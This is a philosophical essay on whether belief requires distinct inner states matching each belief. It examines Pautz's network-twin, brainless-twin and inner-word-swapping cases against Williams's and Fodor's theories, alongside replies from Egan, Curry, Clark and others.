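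One could also doubt that such a twin is possible. Network A only had to sort sentences into true and false, whereas a *Homo habilis* who knows that fruit grows by the stream and that the stream is beyond the ridge has to combine these two facts. Perhaps any network that does this well must contain a separate state for each fact at some level, and researchers now look for such states inside language models. But finding them in actual networks would not be enough to defend the constraint. Its defender would have to show that no possible network could have the twin's dispositions without them.

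### Switching every hour

Pautz also supports his verdict by imagining that you switch back and forth between the two architectures, say once an hour. Your experiences would continue as before and you would be disposed to do the same things in every circumstance, so you would not notice any difference. According to the constraint, however, you would have many beliefs until ten o'clock, none from ten to eleven, and then many again. Pautz thinks it implausible that this could happen without your noticing, and concludes that your beliefs would stay the same.

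Failing to notice a change does not show that there was none. In this story your whole architecture changes every hour, and you don't notice that either. The argument therefore needs the further premise that you would notice losing all your beliefs.

Pautz's setup makes this premise hard to support. Noticing a difference would involve a new experience, such as a moment of surprise, or a change in what you were disposed to do, and he stipulates that there is neither. You would fail to notice anything whether or not your beliefs had gone, so the failure is no evidence either way. Moreover, noticing something means coming to believe it. If the constraint is true, you can't notice the loss while you have no beliefs, and when they return you have no memory of anything unusual.

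Pautz accepts that if someone tampered with your brain while you slept, you might wake up with radically different beliefs and not realise it at first. But he adds that your dispositions to say and do things would change too, whereas in his own cases they stay the same. So he is relying on the claim that if your experiences and dispositions stay the same, your beliefs must too. That claim is already close to surface supervenience, and he gives people who doubt it no new reason to change their minds.

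Suppose that at 9:50 you see a tomato hanging behind a rock, and at 10:10 you walk round the rock and pick it. The obvious explanation is that you believed it was there. If the constraint is true, this explanation is correct when the switch to the network happens at 10:30 but false when it happens at 10:00, even though in both cases you saw the tomato, kept track of where it was and went to get it.

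This consideration isn't decisive, because it is just as natural to explain Blockhead's behaviour by its beliefs. But Blockhead had other defects: it was not conscious, and it had a stored response for every situation it could meet. The twin is conscious, and his network can apply what it has learned to new situations. It is hard to see why lacking matching states should, by itself, deprive him of all his beliefs.

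Matching states would at least settle questions like the one about Clouseau. Suppose you believe there is fruit beside the stream and fish in it. Either belief would be enough to make you go there, and you go. If you have a separate brain state for each belief, it may be a fact that only the one about the fruit made you go. There may be no such fact about the twin, and his dispositions won't supply one, since he would have gone with either belief alone. The difference is real, but it seems to affect how precisely one can say why each of you went, and doesn't seem to be a reason to deny that the twin believes there is fruit by the stream.

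### Looking for separate states at a higher level

The switching argument leaves open whether belief requires separate states. Some philosophers who replied to Ramsey and colleagues say that distributed networks can have separate states after all, which would make step 3 false. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attack the idea that activating the units and links that encode one representation must also activate every other representation encoded in them. They describe a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, this network is very simple and lets you add or delete a single representation even though that representation is spread over the network.

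A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Take a network with four input units and one output unit. Each input is a pattern of 1s and −1s, and the output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. An output of 1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means that the network has no answer. Consider four patterns:

- a = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- b = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- c = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- d = (1, −1, −1, 1)

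With the weights (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), the output is 1 for a, b and c, and 0 for d. If all four weights are changed, to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), the output for d becomes −1, but the outputs for a, b and c are still 1. For input a, the changes to the weights (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25) add up to zero. So in a sense the information about d does not affect the network's answer about a, even though the network uses all the weights that carry it.

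The example works because the four patterns don't interfere with one another. The sentence codes in Network A overlap, so they might interfere. One could also object that the things that come and go separately in the example are terms in a sum, not parts of the network. But if networks like this have separate states at an abstract level, they are evidence against step 3. They aren't evidence for or against the inner isomorphism constraint, because they satisfy it, whereas Pautz's twin is stipulated to have no matching states at any level.

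In *Dealing in Futures*, the philosopher Andy Clark considers whether beliefs might correspond to regions in the space of a neural network's possible activation patterns. His examples come from Paul Churchland, who described a network that tells mines from rocks and another kind of network that might represent a mouse eating sesame seeds. Clark grants that a device that can only sort mines from rocks is too limited to believe anything. But he points out that we would say the same of an equally limited device that used rules and symbols, so the problem isn't that the device is a network. If a creature with behaviour as complex as ours had a region devoted to the mouse eating sesame seeds, it would be hard to deny that something in it corresponds to that belief.

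Clark does not expect to find such regions. Brain damage can take away very specific abilities, such as recognising faces, which suggests to him that the brain divides its work among many networks, each handling a fragment that we have no everyday word for. In his view, saying that someone believes something is a comment on her whole range of skills and knowledge, and the only vehicle of the belief may be the entire organism in its surroundings. If so, many beliefs share one vehicle, which violates the constraint. Clark's proposal also applies to Pautz's twin, because the twin has the whole range of skills even though no part of him corresponds to a particular belief.

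### What people ordinarily mean by belief

Egan accepts that everyday psychology is a theory committed to something like propositional modularity, but she denies that this implies anything about the structure of the brain or of a network. Ramsey and colleagues infer from Network A's lack of separate parts that no single representation in it can have effects of its own. As she says, that doesn't follow, because a representation spread over many units can still have effects.

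She adds that something can be a single cause in one science and an arbitrary collection of things in a more basic one. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. She assumed that it would have no special significance in biochemistry, and argued that geneticists could still say it causes the disease. The example is a poor one, because by the late 1950s biochemists had traced the disease to a change in one amino acid in haemoglobin, but the general point does not depend on it. Beliefs could be distinct causes in everyday psychology even if the states that underlie them have no special significance in a theory of networks.

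Egan also rejects the demand that a single kind of state both endure for years and become active at particular moments. A network's weights might explain a long-standing belief, while its current activation explains a belief in use. She notes that Fodor's approach does not meet this demand either, because it posits inner sentences only for core beliefs and treats the rest as dispositions.

Her own view, which she calls minimalism, is that people take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour but have no opinion about what these causes are made of or how they are organised. Children are competent at ascribing beliefs by about six, and there is no evidence that they have learned anything about cognitive architecture by then. Adults largely agree about who believes what, even though they disagree about what beliefs are or have never considered the question. When they predict one another, it makes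 no difference to them whether beliefs are discrete computational states, large neural structures or "mysterious soulstuff".

A minimalist can deny that behaviour is enough for belief. Egan describes a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists remotely control its movements and speech. The robot has no beliefs of its own that explain what it does, because the Martians' intentions produce its behaviour. Egan therefore requires that no outside agent directly control the subject's body. Pautz's twin easily passes this test. Blockhead may pass it too, because its programmers finished their work before it said anything. If it does, Egan would need another reason to exclude it.

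The philosopher Martin Davies thought that our ordinary conception of a thinker requires more than the right behaviour. Someone who knows what a bachelor is can infer that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and can infer the same about Elmer. Davies held that a single inner mechanism must be involved in both inferences. Distributed networks typically have no such mechanism. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave an example in which the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar resemble one another but share no part that stands for coffee. Davies concluded that if our minds are networks of this kind, we are not believers, and he thought that the only way to avoid this conclusion was to accept behaviourism.

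Egan replies that Davies overlooks a position in between, since one can require inner causes without requiring any particular inner organisation. Davies also overlooks Pautz's position. Pautz requires conscious experience but not matching inner states, so he isn't a behaviourist either.

Other philosophers doubt that people think of beliefs as inner causes at all. Egan's case rests partly on how we talk. "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" seems to name a cause in the same way as "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". She also appeals to attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour, which counts beliefs among the causes they cite. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, thinks recent work, including Krzysztof Posłajko's, has cast doubt on this picture. Curry distinguishes the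 beliefs people ascribe to each other in daily life from the belief states that some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of the mind. He thinks everyday beliefs are not parts of any mechanism.

Curry compares beliefs to colours. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and a single surface can look different to different viewers. Curry concludes that the colours we see depend on a relation between surfaces and perceivers, not just on the surfaces themselves. Similarly, people in different brain states can share a belief, and people in the same brain state can have different beliefs if the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings. Curry holds that everyday beliefs consist in dispositions to act, react, think and feel that make someone count as a believer to those who ascribe beliefs.

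On this view, replacing your brain states with a network would not change your beliefs as long as those dispositions stayed the same. But Curry's view does not clearly support surface supervenience. He says there would be no believers without people or other creatures to ascribe beliefs to them. Someone's beliefs might then depend on facts about the people around her, which could differ while her own behaviour and experience stayed the same.

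Egan and Curry disagree about whether ordinary beliefs are inner causes, but neither gives Williams what he needs. Curry's account requires no inner vehicles. Egan's requires distinct inner causes, but only as everyday psychology describes them. If Williams counted every such cause as a distinct inner state, then on Egan's account all believers would satisfy his constraint whatever was going on inside them, and we would learn nothing from it about how a believer has to work.

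It is also unclear what would count as evidence about the ordinary view. Stich, who had argued with two co-authors that networks threaten belief, later wrote with Ian Ravenscroft in *What is folk psychology?* (1994) that the expression "folk psychology" is importantly ambiguous. What people say about beliefs when asked could differ from whatever guides them when they decide what someone believes. A person might agree that beliefs are separate things inside the head and still, after meeting Pautz's twin and hearing about his network, go on saying that the twin thinks there is a tomato on the vine.

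### Williams's concession

Williams retells the example with Sally in place of *Homo habilis*. Sally's hidden processes are good reasoning in a language of thought, while her twin has a connectionist network. Williams agrees that, on at least one way of filling in the hidden details, the twin plausibly has beliefs and desires. He offers no argument for this, does not mention the hourly switch, and does not try to defend the constraint against the example.

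Williams concedes this only for some networks. One could build a network that only works through an enormous look-up table, and he denies that a twin with such a network would share Sally's rich beliefs. A more favourable case is a network that deals with new situations by using what it has learned from old ones, as Network A did with cats' legs, but on a vastly larger scale. This twin need not share all of Sally's beliefs either. But the constraint is false if the twin believes that there is a tomato on the vine and a rock beneath it, and has no separate inner states for these beliefs.

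Without the constraint, the argument of Ramsey and colleagues is also much weaker. If people ordinarily assume that beliefs are modular, and human memory turns out to be a distributed network, we could conclude that people are wrong about how beliefs work without concluding that nobody has any. Williams never wanted to say that octopuses, aliens or future artificial intelligences must all think in inner sentences.

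## A twin with no brain

In Pautz's second counterexample, nothing happens between the twin's experiences and his actions that could match his beliefs. A lot happens there in the network twin, so a stubborn defender of the constraint could still suspect that some of it matches his beliefs.

### Nothing between experience and action

This time the original is you as you are now, with a language. Pautz imagines a distant possible world in which you have a twin who shares all your surface-level facts, including the sentences you say aloud and to yourself. But interactionist substance dualism, the view familiar from Descartes that mind and body are distinct things that affect each other, is true of your twin. He has no brain, nor a look-up table in its place. When light from a tomato reaches his eyes, it directly causes an experience of a tomato, which directly causes his arm to move.

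In his review of Williams's book, Pautz describes a similar twin of Sally's, who has no rich system of mediating states, "physical or non-physical". This excludes even the hidden workings that a traditional dualist might attribute to the twin's soul. Pautz cites a 1978 paper by Fodor for the example.

Because the brainless twin has no network, nobody can reply, as they could with the network twin, that the matching states exist at some more abstract level or that any network with such abilities would have to contain them. The case also bears on Block's explanation of what is wrong with Blockhead, that its processing is too elementary. The brainless twin has no hidden processing at all, so if he has beliefs, an agent can have beliefs without hidden processing. Block could answer that the twin's conscious reasoning is processing enough.

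The constraint implies that this twin believes nothing. Pautz finds that implausible, and adds that you wouldn't notice if you switched back and forth between your situation and the twin's. This second point is no better as evidence here than it was in the case of the network. Pautz's examples of particular beliefs are more persuasive.

### A tomato and some purple pigs

The first is the belief that a red and round thing is there. The twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, so surely he believes this. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, gives a reason for thinking that the belief needs no further state. He holds that nobody could have a vivid experience of something red and round without being at least disposed to believe that it was there. On Fodor's picture, the experience and the belief are separate representations in the brain, so the link between them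 could regularly fail, like the link between a fire and a fire alarm. Pautz derives a closer connection from the premises that experiences by their nature give us reasons for belief and that beliefs by their nature respond to reasons. He concludes that, unless someone's behaviour points the other way, the best interpretation of her will include the belief that things are as she experiences them. This derivation doesn't rely on any state between experience and action, so it also applies to the twin.

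Treating the twin's experience as the vehicle of his beliefs would not satisfy the constraint, which requires states that come between experience and behaviour, and a different one for each belief. The twin has one experience that supports his beliefs that something is red, that it is round and that it is within reach.

Pautz's second example is the belief that either snow is white or purple pigs can fly. No experience presents this to anyone. It is also hard to think of anything a person without words could do to show that she believed this rather than that either snow is white or green pigs can fly. Pautz says that the twin believes it because he understands and accepts the sentence "either snow is white or purple pigs can fly". He may accept it because he accepts "snow is white", since "A or B" follows from A whatever B is. When you make this inference, a brain process presumably takes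 you from one sentence to the other. The twin's acceptance of the first sentence causes him to accept the second, with no finer process underneath.

A lenient defender of the constraint might count the accepted sentence as the vehicle of this belief, even though it isn't hidden, since the twin can hear it in his head. The tomato belief is the clearer exception because it has no such sentence.

### Believing with and without words

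The two examples correspond to the two halves of Pautz's modified interpretationism. As he states it, "very roughly", A believes that p if and only if either

- the most rationalizing interpretations of A, given what A perceives and does, directly assign A the belief that p, or
- A is disposed to accept, in outer or inner speech, a sentence of a public language that, correctly interpreted, means that p.

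Like Lewis's theory, the first half assigns beliefs to the whole person based on her experiences and dispositions to act. The second half requires an account of what public sentences mean. This account can't always appeal to beliefs with the same content, because when the content is sophisticated, it is supposed to explain those beliefs.

Pautz sketches such an account. The earliest words got their meanings from beliefs that people already had. "Red", for example, became the conventional way of expressing the belief that something is red. People then introduced new words through rules for using them. Under such a rule, speakers are to accept a certain sentence containing the new word in situations that the old words describe in a certain way. The new words can appear in the rules for still newer ones, and after enough rounds the language has words like "democracy". Numbers work a little differently.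 The first few number words expressed beliefs about small groups of things. Speakers then intended each further word in the counting sequence to stand for the next number, and eventually they had a notation for numbers that nobody had ever counted up to. People make mistakes and use any word only finitely many times, so their usage fits many different rules. Pautz says that the most natural of these rules, roughly the simplest, fixes the meaning.

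The theory also needs an account of accepting a sentence. If accepting "there are 167 shells" just meant believing that there are 167 shells, the second half of the theory would be circular. Pautz says that accepting a sentence often involves being disposed to use it in reasoning and planning, but admits he has no general account. He points out that Fodor likewise has to explain what puts a sentence in the belief box without mentioning belief. But the problem is harder for Pautz, because he lists acceptance among the surface-level facts. If the best account of acceptance turned out to involve hidden processing, as accounts of the belief box do, the second half of his theory would no longer rely only on surface-level facts.

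Williams suggests a way to adopt this part of the theory. If accepting a public sentence plays the same functional role as having an inner sentence in the belief box, he sees no reason to think people also have inner copies of their public words. The public words can serve as concepts themselves, and his account of how concepts get their contents can apply to them directly.

### What a person without language could believe

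Williams's book takes the opposite view of the relation between language and belief. It holds that the content of a belief never depends on what any public sentence means. According to *Three Views of Language*, the thesis that thought comes before public language has had wide support in recent analytic philosophy. Pautz accepts it for simple beliefs, but he thinks it fails for beliefs like these:

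- There are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth.
- Either certain laws of quantum mechanics are true or an alien is riding a green zebra while solving differential equations.
- Some people believe that they believe that everything supervenes on the physical, within the inner sphere of possibility.

Pautz invites the reader to describe a possible case in which Sally believes any of these before her group has a language, and he says it can't be done. But if the grounds of such a belief never involve public language, it seems that someone without a language could have them all. So Williams's view seems to imply that Sally could have these beliefs. Modified interpretationism implies that she could not, because her experiences and actions don't suffice for the first half and she has no sentences for the second.

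To test this, Pautz gives Sally a magical mechanism she isn't aware of. It makes her decide to scratch her head, for no apparent reason, only when exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand are in front of her. One could rationalize the scratching by saying that she believes there are exactly that many grains and wants to scratch her head when there are. Pautz thinks this is plainly wrong. To Sally it looks as though there are a lot of grains, and she has no more idea of the exact number than you would.

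A smaller version of the case shows how his theory leads to this verdict. A man called Karl, who also has no language, repeatedly lays three shells on the ground and strings them into a necklace. His experience gives him a reason to believe that there are three shells, and not two or four. Now suppose that a hidden mechanism makes him wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167 shells in a pile. We could interpret him as believing there are 167 shells and wanting to wave when there are 167, or as mistakenly believing there are 168 and wanting to wave when there are 168. Both interpretations fit his behaviour, and his experience gives him no more reason to believe one number than the other, so neither interpretation is the best.

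Pautz also notes that, historically, people developed sophisticated beliefs only after they had invented sophisticated languages. In 2005, Varley and colleagues found that some people with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, were capable of mathematical thought, which seems to be a counterexample. Pautz replies that these people can still understand and accept mathematical sentences. But history shows at most how people acquired such beliefs, and Pautz needs the stronger claim that a human without language could not have had them.

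Williams denies that this is a fact anyone has to explain. He agrees that his theory lets Sally have such beliefs in principle, and he counts this in its favour. His reply deals mainly with numbers and starts from logic, since he holds that creatures without language can in principle have thoughts of any logical complexity. He then uses an idea from the philosopher Crispin Wright and other followers of Frege. One can introduce the concept "the number of" by a single principle:

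The number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and Gs can be paired one to one.

Logic is enough to define this kind of pairing. Zero is then the number of things that are not identical to themselves, one is the number of things identical to zero, two is the number of things identical to zero or to one, and so on. A creature good enough at logic could reach arithmetic this way without any number words.

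It would still have to apply its numbers to the world. Williams describes a creature without language that watches sheep enter a pen and remembers each one. When its memories of eleven different sheep lead it to judge that there are eleven in the pen, it closes the gate because it wants exactly eleven there. If the flock changed, the creature would come to want a different number, so its behaviour isn't a built-in reflex. Williams argues that if this creature can believe that there are eleven sheep, one with a vastly better memory could have equally exact beliefs about millions. It would need to store more memories, but each could be just as simple.

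The herder saw every sheep go in, whereas Sally only looked at a heap, so their cases differ in more than the size of the numbers. Suppose instead that grains of sand had fallen past Sally one a second, and that she remembered every one. After about sixty-one years, her evidence would support 1,920,762,973 better than 1,920,762,974. Pautz's own theory lets a person's whole history of experience give her reasons, so it isn't clear that he can deny her the belief. He restricts his claim to humans with the normal range of experiences, but seeing a grain of sand fall is a normal experience, and only Sally's memory is abnormal. This suggests that Williams is right about numbers. It is less clear that he can explain Pautz's other two examples, because he says only that he would need further resources to do so, such as Lewis's method of defining theoretical terms.

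Pautz could say that Sally's memories support an exact number only if she counts consciously. Williams explicitly allows hidden processing to support one, so they are again disagreeing about hidden facts. Suppose Sally had a rich inner language connected to the world in all the right ways, but ordinary experiences and behaviour. Pautz thinks that her inner language would make no difference to what she believed, and that Williams would find it hard to explain why it didn't.

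### Is the twin possible?

The constraint is a claim about every possible agent, so it has to cover a brainless person who walks about, even though our laws of nature presumably rule one out. Williams can't easily object that the case is far-fetched, because he drew the constraint from Blockhead, which nobody could build either. He could restrict the constraint to creatures with brains, but then it would no longer explain what believing consists in.

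The twin does have to be possible in the widest sense, though. As Williams remarked, this assumes that hidden facts do not ground the surface-level facts the twin shares with you. If your experiences are brain processes, the twin is as impossible as water without hydrogen. He is also impossible if having an experience consists in hidden processing of a certain kind, whatever carries it out.

Pautz answers that even if physicalism is true, it is not necessarily true. This won't satisfy someone who identifies experiences with brain processes, because philosophers generally agree that if two things are identical, they could not have been distinct. But a physicalist can make the weaker claim that certain brain states are enough to produce certain experiences, which allows the same experiences to occur without a brain. In the longer paper, Pautz argues that brain states ground our experiences,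 although being conscious of something isn't identical to any physical relation. He leaves open whether the laws connecting brain states to experiences are necessary or contingent. Either way, the laws specify which experiences come with a brain state and don't imply that every experience has a brain state behind it. Whether the twin is possible therefore depends on which theory of experience is true, which we can't settle by thinking about belief.

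Pautz has another argument that doesn't require the twin to be possible. It requires only that you can't rule out, just by thinking about it, that you are like him. Pautz says that if you discovered that you were a brainless subject interacting directly with your body, you should not conclude that you had no beliefs about tomatoes. Williams argued for the constraint a priori, by reflecting on an imagined machine. But if reflection could establish the constraint, then on finding your skull empty you ought to conclude that you had never believed anything, which seems clearly wrong.

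Bogdan (2015) offers a reason why in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, arguing that everyday talk about minds is a practice of using and sharing information about one another, not an early theory of how minds work inside. If he is right, calling someone a believer has never meant that her skull contains anything in particular.

A defender of the constraint could instead treat it as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. On this view, belief requires matching inner states because human beliefs turned out to involve them. The defender could then agree that if human skulls had turned out to be empty, belief would have turned out to be something else, and still deny that the brainless twin has beliefs. But this claim would need evidence about human brains, so the Blockhead thought experiment could not establish it.

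### Beliefs that are not in mind

Both of Pautz's examples concern beliefs that the twin has in mind, one while he looks at a tomato and one while he considers a sentence. Most beliefs are not in mind at any given moment. Suppose you put a spare key under a flowerpot last week and are now absorbed in a crossword. Something in your brain presumably carries the information about the key. The twin has the same experiences of crossword clues, but with nothing underlying them. Yet he is supposed to have all your dispositions, so if he were locked out, he would go to the flowerpot.

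What makes it true now that the twin would act in these ways? A glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together, and it would have that structure even if nobody ever dropped it. Some philosophers think every disposition needs such a basis, because two things can't differ only in what they would do. Others think some dispositions are bare, meaning that they have no such basis. An electron repels other electrons, and perhaps nothing deeper about it explains why. But all electrons have the same charge and keep it, whereas the twin would need a vast number of bare dispositions, which he gained as he learned things and lost as he forgot them. This isn't obviously impossible, but the example of the electron gives little reason to think it is possible.

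A defender of the constraint might also say that these dispositions are themselves inner states, since they last for years and connect the twin's experiences to his behaviour. But they don't match his beliefs one to one. He would go to the flowerpot only if he believed the key was there, wanted to get in and did not think the door was already open, so the disposition depends on more than his belief about the key. And, as with the network twin, counting dispositions as inner states would let Blockhead satisfy the constraint too.

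Perhaps the twin's dispositions need no present basis, because what he does depends directly on everything he has experienced so far. Putting the key under the flowerpot last week would then help cause his walk there today, with nothing in between to carry the information. This would suit Pautz's theory, which interprets a person in light of her history of experiences. Causes that skip a week are strange, but not obviously contradictory. The larger worry is that the law connecting the twin's history to his actions might be only a list that pairs every possible history with a movement. In that case, Blockhead's table would be in the laws of nature instead of in the machine. Pautz says that the twin contains no table, but he doesn't say what the laws are like, so Williams's concession need not cover every such twin.

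The belief about the tomato mostly avoids this problem. The twin is having the relevant experience as he reaches, and a general law connecting experiences with movements could determine where he would have reached if the tomato had appeared further to the left. That one belief is enough to refute the constraint, provided there can be experience without a brain. But Pautz's case for surface supervenience requires the twin to match everything you would do, including what you would do about a key you are not thinking of. Anyone who thinks dispositions need a basis should doubt that a being with nothing inside could be your surface duplicate.

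## A person whose inner words for red and green are swapped

The network twin and the brainless twin lack inner states that match their beliefs. In another of Pautz's cases, a person has a separate inner state for each belief, as the inner isomorphism constraint requires, but some of these states are swapped for ten seconds. The case tests surface supervenience, which is false if a hidden change could alter what she believes while everything on the surface stays the same. It doesn't test the constraint, because she plainly has beliefs the whole time.

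Pautz aims the case at Fodor's theory of belief, and at Williams's so far as it resembles Fodor's.

### Inner sentences and the case for them

Fodor explained desire as he explained belief, but with a desire box instead of the belief box. A full theory must explain both what puts an inner sentence in a box and what gives the sentence its meaning.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a theory of this kind. They trace the image of the belief box to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. The image is meant to show how different attitudes can share a content. If you can believe that it will rain, you can also hope or deny that it will. On Fodor's theory, this is because you can have different relations to one inner sentence, and each box represents one of these relations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum warn against reading the image as a claim about where the brain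 stores beliefs.

Fodor explained the meaning of inner words by what causes them. Cows cause your inner word for cows, and a horse on a dark night might cause it too. But horses cause it only because cows do, and not the other way round, so the word means cow and not horse. He called this asymmetric dependence. The inner grammar then determines what whole sentences mean.

Fodor first proposed a language of thought in 1975, arguing that the only plausible psychological models of the time presupposed one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, later defenders argued that it best explains certain features of human thought. One is productivity, the ability in principle to think infinitely many different thoughts. If thoughts are built like sentences, a limited stock of parts can yield endlessly many of them. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia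 of Cognitive Science, replacing one part turns the thought that the wave crashed on the beach into the thought that the wave receded on the beach.

Another feature is systematicity. Someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can generally also think that the mouse sees the tiger. We would expect this if both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, but it would be a strange coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured item.

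Even if these arguments about how human thinking works succeed, they don't show that believing something consists in having an inner sentence. Schwitzgebel, for example, could accept that inner sentences produce the dispositions that make up a belief. Pautz suggests that public sentences might explain systematicity and productivity in people who speak. They wouldn't explain the same abilities in a creature without language, but a surface-level theorist can say that inner sentences are the mechanism in that case.

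### Ten seconds at ten o'clock

Suppose you have a language of thought, and for ten seconds your inner words for red and green trade places throughout your cognitive system. Pautz credits the example to Chalmers. During those ten seconds, tomatoes and grass look to you as they always have. You would still accept the English sentences "the tomato looks red" and "the grass looks green", and if anyone asked, you would insist that you hadn't changed your mind about any colours.

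Pautz thinks you would obviously be right about how the tomato and the grass looked, and that your beliefs would stay the same for a while even though your inner words were different. But if the inner words kept their meanings, you would believe for ten seconds that the tomato looked green and the grass looked red. Pautz thinks Williams's 2020 theory might also imply that you had these false beliefs, since the interpretation that makes you most rational overall could still make you wildly irrational for a few seconds.

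The swap has to apply to your memories as well as your perceptions. Otherwise you would remember that tomatoes are red, judge that the one in front of you was green, and be surprised. When the words swap back, the change must also apply to anything you learned in the meantime, or you would later misreport the colour of a fruit you first saw at five seconds past ten.

One might doubt that the words kept their meanings, because for those ten seconds the old word for green does everything that the word for red did before. A smaller change would give less reason for this doubt.

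### The colour chips

In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Pautz describes a smaller change. This time you are an early human without language, so nothing you say to others or to yourself can complicate the case. Some scientists keep you hungry and show you pairs of coloured chips. Pressing a button gets you cheese if the chips look different and an electric shock if they look the same. Once you have learned this, they show you a red chip and a green chip several times in a row, and you press each time.

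Pautz supposes for the sake of argument that Fodor's theory is right about these trials. In the final trial, the chips are the same red and green ones, but a fault between your experience and your belief box puts different sentences in the box. Here they are in English, though of course the inner language is nothing like English:

| | Earlier trials | Final trial |
|---|---|---|
| What you see | a red chip and a green chip | a red chip and a green chip |
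| Belief box, about the chips | "The colours look different" | "The colours look the same" |
| Belief box, about the button | "Pressing when they look different brings cheese" | "Pressing when they look the same brings cheese" |
| Desire box | "I will get cheese" | "I will get cheese" |
| What you do | press | press |

Your behaviour stays the same because the two changes cancel out. In both columns you go from "A" and "pressing when A brings cheese" to pressing. Any sentence can stand in for A, as long as it is the same one in both places. Similarly, a hotel guest who misreads the 6 on both her key and her door as a 9 still gets into her own room.

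Pautz stipulates that you are also disposed to do the same things as before in all other circumstances. This requires more changes than the table shows. Suppose the scientists had shown you two red chips in the final trial. Earlier you would have left the button alone, so you must still be disposed to do so. Seeing two matching chips would therefore have to put "the colours look different" in your belief box, and your inner sentence about the shock would have to change to fit. But the fault can be limited to the chips. Your inner word for "same" could work normally when you compare the shapes of two stones, which makes it easier to say that the word still means same.

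### Secret scrambling

Pautz argues that a natural version of Fodor's theory gives the wrong verdict about the final trial. This version has three premises:

- **The basic theory.** To believe that p is to have an inner sentence in your belief box that means that p, and likewise for desire.
- **Inertia of meaning.** Once an inner sentence has got its meaning from its connections to the world, it tends to keep that meaning, even while those connections are temporarily broken.
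- **The means-end condition.** Suppose that inner sentences b₁, b₂, … and d₁, d₂, … typically interact to cause the actions that, according to the b's, will satisfy the d's. Then the b's are in the belief box and the d's are in the desire box.

Fodor needed the inertia of meaning to explain how people can be wrong. One of his examples is someone who delusionally believes that an inanimate object is alive and starts taking care of it. She is mistaken only if her inner word for "alive" still means alive when she applies it to the object. If its meaning changed to fit her use, her belief would be true.

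Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore tentatively suggested something like the means-end condition. Pautz supports it with the example of Charlie, a chimp who wants termites and pokes a stick into a hole in a tree because he believes this will get him some. If this belief and desire are inner sentences, the sentences must be in his boxes. Pautz can't see what besides meeting the condition would put them there in such a simple case. The condition is only meant to be sufficient, so more sophisticated thinkers may have sentences in their boxes for other reasons.

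The verdict follows in three steps:

1. In the final trial, the sentences "the colours look the same" and "pressing when they look the same brings cheese" combine with "I will get cheese" to make you press. If those two sentences were true, pressing would get you the cheese. By the means-end condition, they are in your belief box.
2. By the inertia of meaning, they still mean what they usually mean.
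3. By the basic theory, you believe that the colours look the same.

So you believe that the chips look alike while you stare at a red one and a green one, and you have also got the rule about the button wrong. Neither you nor anyone watching could tell. Pautz calls this secret scrambling and thinks it doesn't happen. In his view, you still believe that the colours look different, but a different brain state now realises that belief.

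The means-end condition matters because it separates the colour chips from an earlier case. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) imagines that a brain scanner finds the inner sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's belief box. But Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are three feet tall at most, and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks she doesn't believe they are born six feet tall. Pautz points out that a follower of Fodor can agree by denying that a sentence with so little influence on Andi is in her belief box. This reply is harder to give about the colour chips, because the swapped sentences make you press the button.

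In another of Pautz's cases, desires are scrambled too. You are starving, and you spend five minutes devouring vanilla ice cream, which you have never tasted before. For ten seconds of that time, the ice cream tastes as good as ever, but the inner sentence "this tastes horribly bitter and disgusting" is in your belief box and "I will have this bitter, disgusting stuff in my mouth" is in your desire box. Together, the two sentences keep you eating. On the liberal version of Fodor's theory, which has the means-end condition, you briefly want a mouthful of something you believe to be disgusting.

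A theory can face this problem even if it doesn't treat inner states as sentences. In his review of Williams's book, Pautz imagines a woman, Sally, with a brain state that has always occurred when she saw a lion and has made her flee. Late in her life, a pebble triggers this state once, and it makes her reach for the pebble. If the state's meaning depends on its role over her whole life, Sally secretly believes for a moment that a lion is in front of her.

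Pautz would avoid this by interpreting Sally herself, based on her experiences and what she is disposed to do at that moment. Interpreting the whole person instead of her separate states isn't enough. If we interpreted Sally's total brain state by what such states generally do, as Lewis interpreted the states of his calculators, a fault could still give her a belief that she shows no sign of having.

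### Stricter conditions and secret losing

A follower of Fodor could say that the means-end condition is too weak and that the scrambled sentences aren't in the boxes. She would then need a further condition that those sentences fail to meet. Pautz suggests that an inner sentence can't be in your belief box if it is radically at odds with your experience, and can't be in your desire box if it is at odds with every sane set of values. These two conditions exclude both of the strange sentences about the ice cream.

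But then your belief box contains nothing about how the ice cream tastes. Some defenders of inner sentences say you also implicitly believe whatever follows immediately from a sentence in the box, but no sentence in the box implies anything about the taste. So for ten seconds, while you devour the ice cream, you have no opinion about its taste and no desire to eat it. Then your old belief and desire return. Pautz calls this secret losing, and he finds it as hard to believe as secret scrambling.

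He also argues that strict conditions fail in real cases. People believe things that go against all their evidence, and some want things that no sane set of values would recommend. Fodor insisted on this and welcomed the conclusion that "people can believe things that are arbitrarily mad".

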